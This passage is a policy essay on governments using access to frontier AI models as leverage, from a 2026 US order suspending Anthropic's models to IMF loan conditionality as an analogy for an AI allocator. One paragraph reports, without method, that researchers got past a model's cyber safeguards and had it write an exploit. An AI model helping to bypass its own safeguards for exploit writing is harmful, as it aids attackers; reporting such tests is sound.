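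The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, has a more commercial purpose. Groups of American companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models and applications to sell abroad, and federal agencies help with finance and diplomacy. The order requires little of a buyer's government beyond respect for export controls. It also aims to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries, which in practice makes them more dependent on American technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS (2025) observed at the time that foreign governments already worried about Washington using its economic power in digital matters as it had in trade.

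Washington has also sold China, its main rival, access to advanced chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. This arrangement would let Washington collect proceeds as well as decide on access. But *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing discouraged its own AI companies from buying the H200, even though it was better than any Chinese chip they could get. Beijing wanted their orders to go to Chinese chipmakers. A country that can wait may refuse a good offer so that it can develop its own alternative.

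### Eighteen days in June 2026

All these measures concerned hardware or weights. In June 2026 the American government intervened for the first time in who could use a model already on sale.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations received it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order from the Commerce Department on 12 June to withhold both versions from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the order, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check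 its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was security. The letter described a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one.

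Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's later tests of that report, in which every other model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its tests are not neutral evidence. If they are right, this technique gave Chinese military intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. The government may have had wider concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

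Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also cut off cyber defenders working for allied countries, whom it might have been expected to help.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter left the ban on Fable in place. It also reserved Lutnick's right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, decided by name which organisations in the world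 could use what was probably the most capable cybersecurity model.

OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman did not object to safety testing but wrote that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports.

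Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. His letter recorded three undertakings by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to tell the government about any malicious activity

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, under which the government would get early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help evaluate them, and a "significant compute allocation" for its own testing and research.

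Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI to influence another nation. The June order withheld AI from all nations at once, without requiring any foreign government to change anything. The conditions applied to an American company, but they cover models that did not yet exist and give one government early access to systems that the rest of the world will use.

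The economic harm was probably slight. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so most customers had a nearly equal substitute. The same order would harm a country more if it cut off a model with no close rival.

### A power that needs only a letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler replied to a Republican critic that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of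 their models if they did not follow the voluntary process.

That process comes from an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. Developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, but after June it would be risky for a company to refuse.

It is doubtful that the Commerce Department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had it. *Harvard Law Review* adds that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, so it is hard to argue that the company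 has released the technology.

The government's best reply is that users can extract part of the technology through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because export rules allow companies to share compiled software with foreigners in the United States even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

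One customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. If such a challenge succeeded in court, the department would lose its quickest way of cutting off a hosted model but keep its authority over chips.

### Allies in the queue

Foreign governments noticed how little effort the cut-off had taken. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, urged Washington to avoid "discriminatory" steps against partners, according to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* report on the "trusted partner" talks around the G7 summit. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios he wanted partners to help design the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*).

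The EU and several European governments kept working with the United States. In the last week of June they joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. An EU delegation continued to negotiate over frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity in the same talks. Combining the subjects makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one for concessions on another, and the Commission seems to have seen the risk. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

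Since then the White House has become more closely involved in choosing who gets new models. Until July the American companies made that choice, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the change. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it. American companies have been keen to join the trusted partner programme but unsure exactly how to qualify, judging by The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

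Allies have obtained weak promises of access. In late August the interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries committed to "enabling timely access to frontier models", but their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), gave no dates and named no models. A month later, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch in June, but Anthropic withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute and supplied it only to American organisations.

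An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This security aim also has a competitive side, because if a model finds flaws in software that everyone uses, the organisations that get the model first can repair their systems first.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, and granted it in September. OpenAI, by contrast, gave ENISA its new model within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The June order came during Anthropic's negotiations, so the company may not have been the only cause of the delay. Even in September, ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a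 3-month delay*.

*Chicago Policy Review* expects such differences to become permanent, with close allies getting better versions sooner and other countries getting versions that are delayed, monitored, limited or easy to withdraw. The supplier of a hosted model can keep changing what it does and who may use it, whereas a fighter aircraft hardly changes after delivery. The article argues that this power is limited because American AI companies need customers worldwide to pay for their next models, so Washington would weaken the companies that give it leverage if it made access too unreliable.

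None of these accounts describes Washington asking an ally to change a domestic law in return for a model. Europe also has some leverage. The EU's AI Act lets regulators evaluate the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe, and they have been able to enforce it since August. The Commission had said it would use its powers to seek access if necessary. A country with a small market could pass the same law, but the companies might stop selling there.

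### Companies choosing their users

AI companies limited access to approved users before the government did. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it early with selected partners, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave its Mythos model to over forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, according to Techzine. They could use it only for defence, to repair important software before attackers had a model as good.

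Anthropic chose the forty recipients. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the first were mainly American, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access when they learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks used every day. No EU institution could see what it had found. Three Japanese banks reportedly did get the model, after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Semafor cites this as a sign that access was becoming entangled with foreign policy, and it suggests that Anthropic never decided entirely on its own who got the model.

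By July Anthropic planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. As far as anyone has reported, it has not asked any government to change a policy, but its terms can still affect public business. In the talks with ENISA, one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

Glasswing's main purpose was security, and the case for it is good. A model that finds thousands of flaws in the world's software is better given to the people who maintain that software than sold to the general public. Commercial interests also played a part, since the companies often included their large business customers among those given access to their most powerful models.

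### Where refused users go

The best evidence against any allocator's power is that users go elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the export controls, describe how quickly competitors responded in June. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. The Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

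Graylin and Rosenwasser deny that any of this was coincidence. But frontier models take a long time to train, so the order can only have influenced when the companies released their models and how they advertised them. The releases do show that alternatives already existed. In the same month, American officials said that Chinese and Japanese models had gained on the leading American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

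Usage has also shifted toward Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, they handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the usage among the top models in 2026. These figures exaggerate the shift because people who use such a service are the most willing to switch, and because companies that buy directly from OpenAI are not counted. Still, so large a change would be hard to explain if the Chinese models were much worse.

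Fear of another cut-off like June's can explain little of the rise, because Graylin and Rosenwasser published these figures less than three weeks after the order. Price is a likelier reason, since they report that the Chinese models cost a fraction as much. The figures are therefore better evidence that a second-best model is good enough for much ordinary business than that restrictions drive users away. Some suppliers do worry about control. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate".

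The alternatives are less comfortable for governments. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model. Beijing cannot take back weights that Singapore has already downloaded, but it could stop Chinese companies from publishing the next version. *Chicago Policy Review* argues that Europe would become more deeply dependent on China, and do more damage to its own industry, if it turned from American AI to Chinese.

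Several allies are therefore paying for AI of their own. France's defence ministry has hired the French company Mistral to keep military intelligence on French servers. South Korea has HyperCLOVA X, a large model trained on Korean language and culture. In Britain, a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans to build what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. The European Commission has proposed support for European AI and data centres. RUSI expects the June cut-off to strengthen such efforts but doubts they will bring real independence.

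The doubt comes from the difference in spending. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, while the largest American technology companies will spend about $725 billion on theirs in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Europe has roughly a tenth of the operating AI compute of the United States, and Uppsala University (2026) expects a substantial gap to remain through 2030. New methods of training a model across several sites might let European countries pool their chips, but this would not increase the total number of chips, and nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these methods at the scale of the largest models.

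A data centre on home soil does not always put a country beyond a foreign government's reach. Just Security notes that American cloud companies, which must obey American law, operate some of the main facilities in Canada's programme.

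## How did IMF loan conditions come to cover whole economies?

Governments have attached few conditions to AI so far, mainly Washington's requests for tighter export controls and for investment in American data centres. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also started with few. For about four decades it mainly asked borrowers to cut their budget deficits, tighten credit and devalue their currencies. By 1998 its loan agreements also covered bankruptcy law, share ownership and the marketing of cloves. The IMF's official purpose had hardly changed, so the charter of a body that allocates AI may be a poor guide to what its conditions will eventually cover.

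### How a conditional loan works

The IMF has 191 members. Each contributes money according to its quota, its assigned share of the total. The IMF lends from this pool to members with a balance-of-payments problem, meaning they cannot get enough foreign currency to pay for their imports and foreign debts. By then private lenders have usually stopped lending to the country or demand interest it cannot afford. The IMF will still lend if the government agrees to change its economic policies. Conditionality means making money or access depend on what the recipient does.

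The IMF's own guide to conditionality describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The government and IMF staff negotiate a programme. The government sets it out in a letter of intent, usually with a memorandum that lists the policies in detail.
2. The government takes any prior actions, which are steps it must complete before the IMF's Executive Board will approve the loan.
3. The Board approves the loan and the IMF pays the first instalment.
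4. The Board reviews progress at intervals, typically every three or six months, and decides whether to release the next instalment.

The borrowing government officially has "primary responsibility" for choosing the programme's policies, but it writes its letter of intent knowing what the IMF's Board will accept.

| Type of condition | What it is | If the country misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A step the country must take first | The Board does not approve the money |
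| Quantitative performance criterion | A number the government can control, such as its deficit | The country needs a waiver from the Board |
| Indicative target | A more flexible number, useful when forecasts are uncertain | The Board weighs it with everything else |
| Structural benchmark | A reform that is often hard to express as a number | The Board weighs it with everything else |

Bangladesh accepted 20 conditions for a $4.7 billion IMF programme, according to The Daily Star's *Govt commits to 20 IMF conditions*. Two were performance criteria, which set a minimum for foreign currency reserves and a maximum budget deficit of 3.3% of GDP. The indicative targets included minimums for tax revenue and priority social spending.

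Sri Lanka's case in April 2026 shows how prior actions can make an IMF payment depend on a country's energy prices. Its government and IMF staff had agreed on policies that would release about $700 million. *IMF Board Decision on Sri Lanka Expected by June* (Farzan, 2026) reported that the country still had to complete two prior actions before the staff could take the case to the Board. *IMF completes EFF reviews, commends Sri Lanka, pushes reforms* (Daily FT, 2026) listed the remaining hurdles as setting energy prices that covered costs and finishing the restructuring of the country's foreign debt.

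That board decides whether to grant waivers, which gives it a good deal of discretion. It can excuse a missed performance criterion if it believes the programme will still succeed, for instance because the government missed the target by a small amount or is already correcting the problem. In a 2005 review, the IMF acknowledged that it was still using waivers to give borrowers flexibility after they had missed a criterion, especially over timing.

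### From budget deficits to cloves

Under its founding treaty, the IMF lends so that members can correct imbalances in their foreign payments without harming their own or other countries' prosperity. For a long time it took this as a reason to stay out of most domestic policy. It might require a government to halve its deficit, but the government chose which taxes to raise or which spending to cut. *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) calls this approach the "doctrine of economic neutrality".

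The IMF adopted its first guidelines on loan conditions in 1968 and a second set in 1979. The 1979 guidelines required staff to pay due regard to a borrower's social and political objectives, and normally limited performance criteria to broad economic quantities such as credit and reserves. The criteria could cover other subjects only in exceptional cases, when a measure was essential to the programme because of its effect on the wider economy.

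These exceptions became routine in the 1980s and 1990s. Kentikelenis and colleagues attribute this to new economic ideas and to pressure from the United States, which wanted programmes to free up markets as well as balance budgets. The IMF attributes it to its growing involvement in poor countries and in countries leaving communism, where several deep problems could hold back growth at once. Both explanations are probably right. A government without a working banking system can't simply tighten credit, and the IMF was likely to pay attention to the losses of state companies because its largest shareholder, the United States, favoured privatisation.

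The older conditions set targets, such as a limit on the deficit, and the government chose how to meet them. The new structural conditions specified the policies themselves, such as selling the telephone company or making the central bank independent. Iceland's 2009 programme required "approval by cabinet of a strategy to phase out capital controls". In 2014 Ukraine made a much broader promise, a plan to "eliminate, streamline, simplify and clarify" its laws and rules on economic activity.

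The Asian financial crisis made such conditions notorious. In December 1997 South Korea was running out of dollars to repay short-term foreign loans, and the IMF agreed to lend it about $21 billion. Among much else, Korea agreed to let foreigners own half the shares of a listed company instead of 26%, and to phase out import rules that kept out Japanese goods. The American economist Martin Feldstein objected that Korea's problem was a temporary shortage of dollars, and that Japan and the United States had wanted several of these changes for years. In January 1998 Indonesia's president, Suharto, signed an agreement with the IMF to break up the country's clove monopoly and end special support for a national car project, both of which were run by one of his sons.

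The argument for these conditions was that foreign investors were leaving partly because they no longer trusted how business worked in the two countries, and that the currencies would not recover until those investors returned. This had some merit, particularly in Indonesia. But if repayment depends on investors' confidence, the IMF has a reason to ask for changes to anything investors dislike.

After the Asian programmes drew heavy criticism, the IMF began what it called streamlining. In 2002 it admitted that its staff had come to interpret some of the earlier guidance, including the limits on structural conditions, so loosely that the guidance had lost much of its force. Guidelines issued that year, which still apply, "normally" restrict conditions to the IMF's core areas. These are economic stability, the financial system, and monetary, fiscal and exchange rate policy, together with "closely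 related structural measures". Conditions outside the core may need a more detailed explanation of why they are critical.

This limit is weak because fiscal policy already includes pensions, public wages, fuel subsidies and the price of electricity from a loss-making state company. For conditions on anything further removed, the guidelines require a stronger justification, but it is written by the same staff who want the condition.

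### Counting the conditions

Kentikelenis and colleagues searched 4,590 loan documents from 1985 to 2014 and found 55,465 conditions, which applied to 131 countries. They counted how many conditions each borrower had in force each year. The number rose in the late 1980s and reached a median of about 42 between 1996 and 2007. It fell to between 33 and 35 just after the 2008 financial crisis, then rose to 44 in 2014. Russia in 1998 and Ukraine in 1999 had the most conditions, with more than 140 each.

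Most conditions throughout the period were numerical targets. Structural conditions were rare in the mid-1980s, peaked at an average of about 16 per country in 1998–99, and then levelled off at about 12. They fell sharply in 2008. Dawn's *The lender that governs* cites the IMF's 2011 review, which found about 10 structural conditions per programme a year in 2008–10, down from 17 or more. By 2014, however, the average per country was back to 12.1, the same as in 2001–07.

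The conditions also came to cover more subjects. In the mid and late 1990s, 70–80% of programmes had at least one condition on state-owned companies, and 50–60% still did in the last years of the data. In 2014, 63% of programmes had conditions on institutions such as legal systems, competition law and business regulation.

Some of the decline since the 1990s may be because less was left to reform. The countries that borrowed most often had a median of two conditions a year on state companies until 2008 and none afterwards. Countries that had seldom borrowed before had a median of one after 2008. Kentikelenis and colleagues point out that decades of IMF programmes had already led the regular borrowers to sell, restructure or close many of their state companies.

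Counts like these are a crude measure, as Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge. Privatising a railway counts the same as publishing a report. The counts also combine reforms the IMF forced on governments with reforms that governments wanted anyway and were glad to blame on the IMF. They are therefore good evidence that programmes covered more of the economy, but much weaker evidence of how far the IMF changed what governments did.

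The IMF concluded its latest review of programme design and loan conditions in September 2026. *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025) set out a plan to cover 132 programmes approved from 2018 to 2024. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that programmes should now avoid excessive conditions and concentrate on measures essential to stability. The IMF will also pilot a "Medium-Term Structural Reform Strategy" to prioritise reforms. It has been promising fewer and better-chosen conditions since 2001, so the promise alone is not much evidence that its conditions will change.

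### How far countries comply

A long list of conditions gives the IMF little power if borrowers ignore it. A 2007 evaluation by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office examined more than 200 programmes from 1995 to 2004 and found that governments had met only about half of the structural conditions on time. The office also found the conditions "very detailed, not obviously critical, and often felt to be intrusive", as Kentikelenis and colleagues record.

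*Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018), a follow-up by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found some progress in cutting the number of conditions. It also noted that the IMF had abolished structural performance criteria, the strict conditions that required a waiver if a country missed them. Data from Kentikelenis and colleagues show a surge in structural benchmarks, which need no waiver, after that change in 2009, so the IMF had made individual reforms less binding without asking for fewer of them.

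Some borrowers meet far more than half of their conditions. IMF (2026) reported that Togo had met seven of its eight structural benchmarks since its previous completed review, including measures on public finances and the oversight of state companies. This is only one review of one country, and the Togolese government may have wanted most of the reforms anyway.

Low compliance is evidence against the claim that the IMF governed its borrowers. A government that could miss half its structural conditions and still hope for the next instalment had more freedom than it did on paper. But it could not choose in advance which conditions to miss, and its officials had to spend time on all of them.

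### What the conditions are for

The IMF defends its conditions as protecting money that belongs to all its members. A bank that lends for a house can take the house if the borrower stops paying, but the IMF has no similar collateral when it lends to a country. It relies on better policies to get its money back, which it can then lend to the next country in trouble. Without conditions, it would have to lend less, charge more or turn away the countries that need it most. Those countries would then have to cut imports at once, which is usually worse than an IMF programme.

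This is a strong argument for having some conditions. The IMF has lost very little money, although conditions may not be the only reason. Borrowers tend to repay the IMF before other creditors because they may need to borrow from it again.

It is more doubtful that detailed conditions make programmes work better. A 2009 research survey by Axel Dreher found no empirical evidence that conditions made programmes more likely to succeed or governments more committed to them, according to a Chatham House essay critical of conditionality. Such effects are hard to measure because countries borrow when they are already in trouble. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reported in 2024 that the Fund's largest programmes had prescribed similar policies to countries with different starting points. If each condition came from a careful diagnosis, the policies would probably vary more.

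In the 2026 review, the IMF found that recent programmes had delivered money quickly and spared countries harsher cuts. Countries that kept up their reforms had rebuilt their reserves, but repeated shocks and poor implementation had kept others from recovering.

### How a narrow test produces a wide agenda

The IMF asks whether a country will be able to repay its loan, and the answer depends on much of the country's economy. To repay, a government needs foreign currency and a budget under control. The budget depends on how well the government collects taxes, which depends partly on whether tax officials take bribes. It also depends on losses at the state electricity company, which depend on electricity prices, and the government's willingness to raise those prices may depend on help for poor households. An economist can defend each of these links, and together they give the IMF a reason to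 care about courts, wages, social spending and electricity prices, without anyone having decided to widen its mandate.

Mission creep is the gradual spread of an organization's work beyond its original purpose. Kentikelenis and colleagues take the term from Sarah Babb and Ariel Buira, who argued in 2005 that the IMF's conditions had gone well beyond what its founders intended. The repayment test did little to stop this, because it rules out only policies with no plausible effect on a country's finances.

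Climate lending shows how broadly this reasoning can be applied. In 2022 the IMF set up a Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which makes 20-year loans to help countries prepare for long-term shocks and has so far concentrated on climate change. Its stated aims include contributing to borrowers' long-term balance-of-payments stability. Hicklin (2024), in *The IMF's Resilience and Sustainability Trust*, counted 195 reform measures in the first 17 programmes, an average of 11 to 12 each. Some might not pass a strict test of importance. Many dealt with procedure and would not by themselves change economic behaviour enough, and it was unclear why some countries had to make a reform that others did not. Climate shocks can affect repayment, since a hurricane can wipe out a small island's exports, but Hicklin notes that many reforms have some plausible link to resilience.

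Hicklin favours a bolder programme with fewer, more important conditions. The lenders worried instead that countries would use easy climate loans to avoid the tougher terms of ordinary programmes, and then fail to repay. So they required every borrower to have a regular IMF programme or credit line as well, which meant that a loan for sea walls also came with conditions on the budget.

Conditions also multiply because governments meet them in ways the IMF dislikes, which gives it a reason to leave them less choice next time. The IMF (2019) found that governments often reduced their deficits by cutting public investment, which could hurt future growth, when they might have raised revenue or trimmed current spending. It suggested more detailed targets, such as a minimum level of important public investment, whereas the old doctrine let governments choose what to cut.

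Critics of the IMF have also contributed to the pressure for more conditions. For decades they complained that IMF programmes led governments to cut health and education, and the IMF responded partly by adding minimum levels of social spending to its conditions. In July 2026 Transparency International's *2026 Review of IMF Program Design and Conditionality* called for more ambitious and enforceable measures against corruption. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* recommends stronger social and environmental safeguards, and also finds that countries aligned with Western shareholders tend to get easier terms. These goals are all reasonable, and people who care about them turn to the IMF because it has leverage over governments.

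Opposition to the 2026 review was mostly about how severe programmes should be. Eurodad's *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026) announced an open letter from more than 130 organisations, which feared that the IMF would again want spending cuts early in a programme. Most IMF directors supported earlier cuts where they were necessary and feasible, though several warned against a general rule for poor and fragile countries. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) accused the Fund of returning to "failed shock therapy", but welcomed the Board's recognition that programmes should take account of who bears the cost.

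The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, has also complained about mission creep. In April 2025 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF suffered from it and spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. He wanted the IMF to focus on economic stability again. The United States had helped to widen the IMF's agenda in the 1980s, so it was objecting to the subjects more than to a wide agenda.

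Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) reports that "a few Directors" questioned whether climate work had crowded out the core mandate, while most of the Board wanted to keep supporting it. The repayment test could not settle the disagreement, because Bessent could call climate a distraction from financial stability while a director from a Caribbean island could call it the main threat to financial stability at home.

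### A test of safety

Under most plans for an AI allocator, it would assess whether a country can use advanced AI without endangering others, much as the IMF assesses whether a country can repay a loan. Safety depends on at least as many things as repayment does. Thieves might steal a model's weights, so the allocator would care about security at data centres and who works there. Smugglers might move chips across the border, so it would care about customs and whether customs officers take bribes. A coup could put the systems in worse hands, so it would also care about the army and elections.

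No allocator has made such demands. But the Diffusion Rule's assurances extended to clean energy, even though the rule was largely about keeping chips away from China. Forethought's draft treaty makes good standing depend partly on avoiding "other aggressive action", which members could interpret as broadly as IMF staff interpreted their guidelines.

Safety is also harder to check afterwards than repayment. A loan has a set amount and due date, so everyone eventually knows whether the country repaid it. If a country uses advanced AI for ten years without a disaster, the allocator's conditions may have prevented one, or they may have been unnecessary. The IMF can compare well over a hundred programmes and learn that some of its conditions did not help. An AI allocator would, with luck, have very few disasters to learn from, and officials would hesitate to drop a condition that nobody could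 show was useless.

An allocator could instead set only numerical limits. Like a quantitative performance criterion, a ban on training models above 10^27 FLOP would leave a country free to run its schools, taxes and industries however it likes, so it would be much less intrusive than a list of structural reforms. The IMF's 1979 guidelines had a similar aim, but they failed because they made an exception for measures that seemed essential. An AI treaty would almost certainly need an exception too, since nobody can foresee every way a new system might be dangerous.

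### Permanent users

In principle, a country borrows from the IMF during a crisis, repays the loan and leaves the programme. China did this in the 1980s, when it took a single one-year loan with 28 conditions. In 2014 the IMF had 188 members and only 35 active programmes. Most governments could ignore its views on their electricity prices in any given year.

Many countries spend most of their time in IMF programmes. Kentikelenis and colleagues identify 23 that were in them for at least 19 of the 30 years from 1985 to 2014. Mauritania was in them for 25 years and accumulated 1,058 conditions, about 42 a year. McIntire (2026), in *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro*, reports that nine of the 15 long-term users in 2012 had been on a similar list ten years earlier. McIntire, a critic of the Fund, also cites a 2002 evaluation that linked prolonged use of its ordinary loans to lower growth, even after allowing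 for the state of the borrowing countries.

These long-term users are the better comparison for AI. A country that builds its hospitals, tax office and factories around an allocator's models will need them every year, and probably more over time. It cannot end that dependence by repaying a loan. If IMF experience is any guide, a long relationship gives the allocator many occasions to add conditions, though countries with persistent problems would probably borrow often and face many conditions in any case.

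Rich countries would also use an AI allocator, and this could restrain the conditions it sets. The people who set IMF conditions mostly represent governments that do not expect to borrow, so they can ask Mauritania for reforms those governments would not accept at home. If Germany and Japan needed the same AI on the same terms as everyone else, they would have a reason to keep those terms light. Forethought's draft lacks much of this protection, because members would set terms for non-members that they did not face themselves.

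### Money already paid and access that can stop

Once the IMF has paid an instalment, it can't take the money back. It can only withhold the next one, so a government that expects to manage without further instalments can stop complying. A large borrower may even have more bargaining power than the IMF. McIntire reports that Argentina, Egypt, Ecuador, Pakistan and Ukraine together owed more than 70% of all outstanding IMF credit in 2026. A default by any one of them would badly hurt the IMF, so it has a motive to waive unmet conditions and keep lending.

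An allocator that supplies AI through an API does not have this problem, because it is not waiting for repayment. It can end the service immediately, as Anthropic did worldwide in June when the American government ordered it to exclude foreigners. Doing so would forfeit the customer's fees but might leave the customer without a working tax system. The allocator could also apply pressure in small steps, by slowing the service, raising the price or supplying an older model. A country would easily believe a threat to slow its AI by 10% over a minor breach, but would doubt a threat to shut down its hospitals.

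Conditions on AI access might achieve higher compliance than the IMF's 50%, because the allocator could match the penalty to the offence and impose it without waiting for the next review. It would lose this advantage once a country had downloaded the model's weights, so an allocator that wanted to keep its leverage would have a reason not to release them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A country goes to the IMF when it has run out of foreign currency, often partly because of its own policies, and the loan conditions are supposed to correct whatever caused the shortage. A country that wants AI has no such problem to correct, so an allocator has no similar reason to examine its budget or labour laws. If the allocator sold access for cash and distributed none of the proceeds, it might keep to security more closely than the IMF kept to exchange rates.

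Sharing the proceeds would bring the two much closer together. A body that paid poor countries a share of AI profits would soon hear that some government had stolen the money or spent it on weapons. Its members would want audits, then rules on spending, and then perhaps minimum budgets for schools. The body could avoid this by paying without conditions, but its directors would have to defend that policy after every scandal.

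The harm at stake is also different, because a loan default costs creditors money, while someone who uses an advanced AI system to make a pathogen may kill people in countries that never dealt with the allocator. This danger justifies stricter conditions than a loan does, including some that a reasonable government would resent. It also makes those conditions harder to oppose. A finance minister can argue that a deficit target is too tight, but few ministers would want to argue publicly that a safety rule is too strict.

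Competition would probably affect lenders and AI suppliers in the same way. Chatham House cites a 2017 study of 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013, in which each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid was associated with 15% fewer conditions from the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution for development. Aid from rich Western countries was associated with more conditions. The study can't rule out other explanations, but its results are consistent with the Bank asking for less when governments could get money elsewhere. Chinese open-weight models could give countries the same bargaining power over AI, as long as China keeps publishing them and the countries can get chips to run them.

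## Did the rules against political decisions keep the IMF and the World Bank neutral?

Borrowers might accept a long list of conditions more readily if they knew that every country in the same position got the same list. The governments that founded the World Bank in 1944 tried to guarantee this by forbidding it to consider politics. An AI allocator's charter would very likely contain a similar rule.

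Article IV, Section 10 of the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the founding treaty of the World Bank's original lending arm, bars the Bank and its officers from interfering in a member's political affairs or letting the member's political character influence their decisions. "Only economic considerations shall be relevant to their decisions", and they must weigh these impartially. The IMF's treaty has no such clause, but Joseph Gold, once the Fund's general counsel, argued that the treaty has the same effect because the IMF's stated purposes must guide all its decisions and those purposes are economic.

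### What counts as economic

In November 1990 the Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, wrote a memorandum on what the rule allowed (now in a declassified folder, World Bank Group Archives, *PRDDR*). The Bank had begun by financing projects such as dams and roads, whose returns are fairly easy to separate from the government's politics. Since 1980 it had also lent to support policy reforms, relying on a clause that allowed loans without a specific project in "special circumstances". Some of these loans required governments to dismiss civil servants, reorganise ministries or sell state companies. In a 1989 study, the Bank went further. It blamed Africa's economic problems on a crisis of governance and recommended independent courts and a free press.

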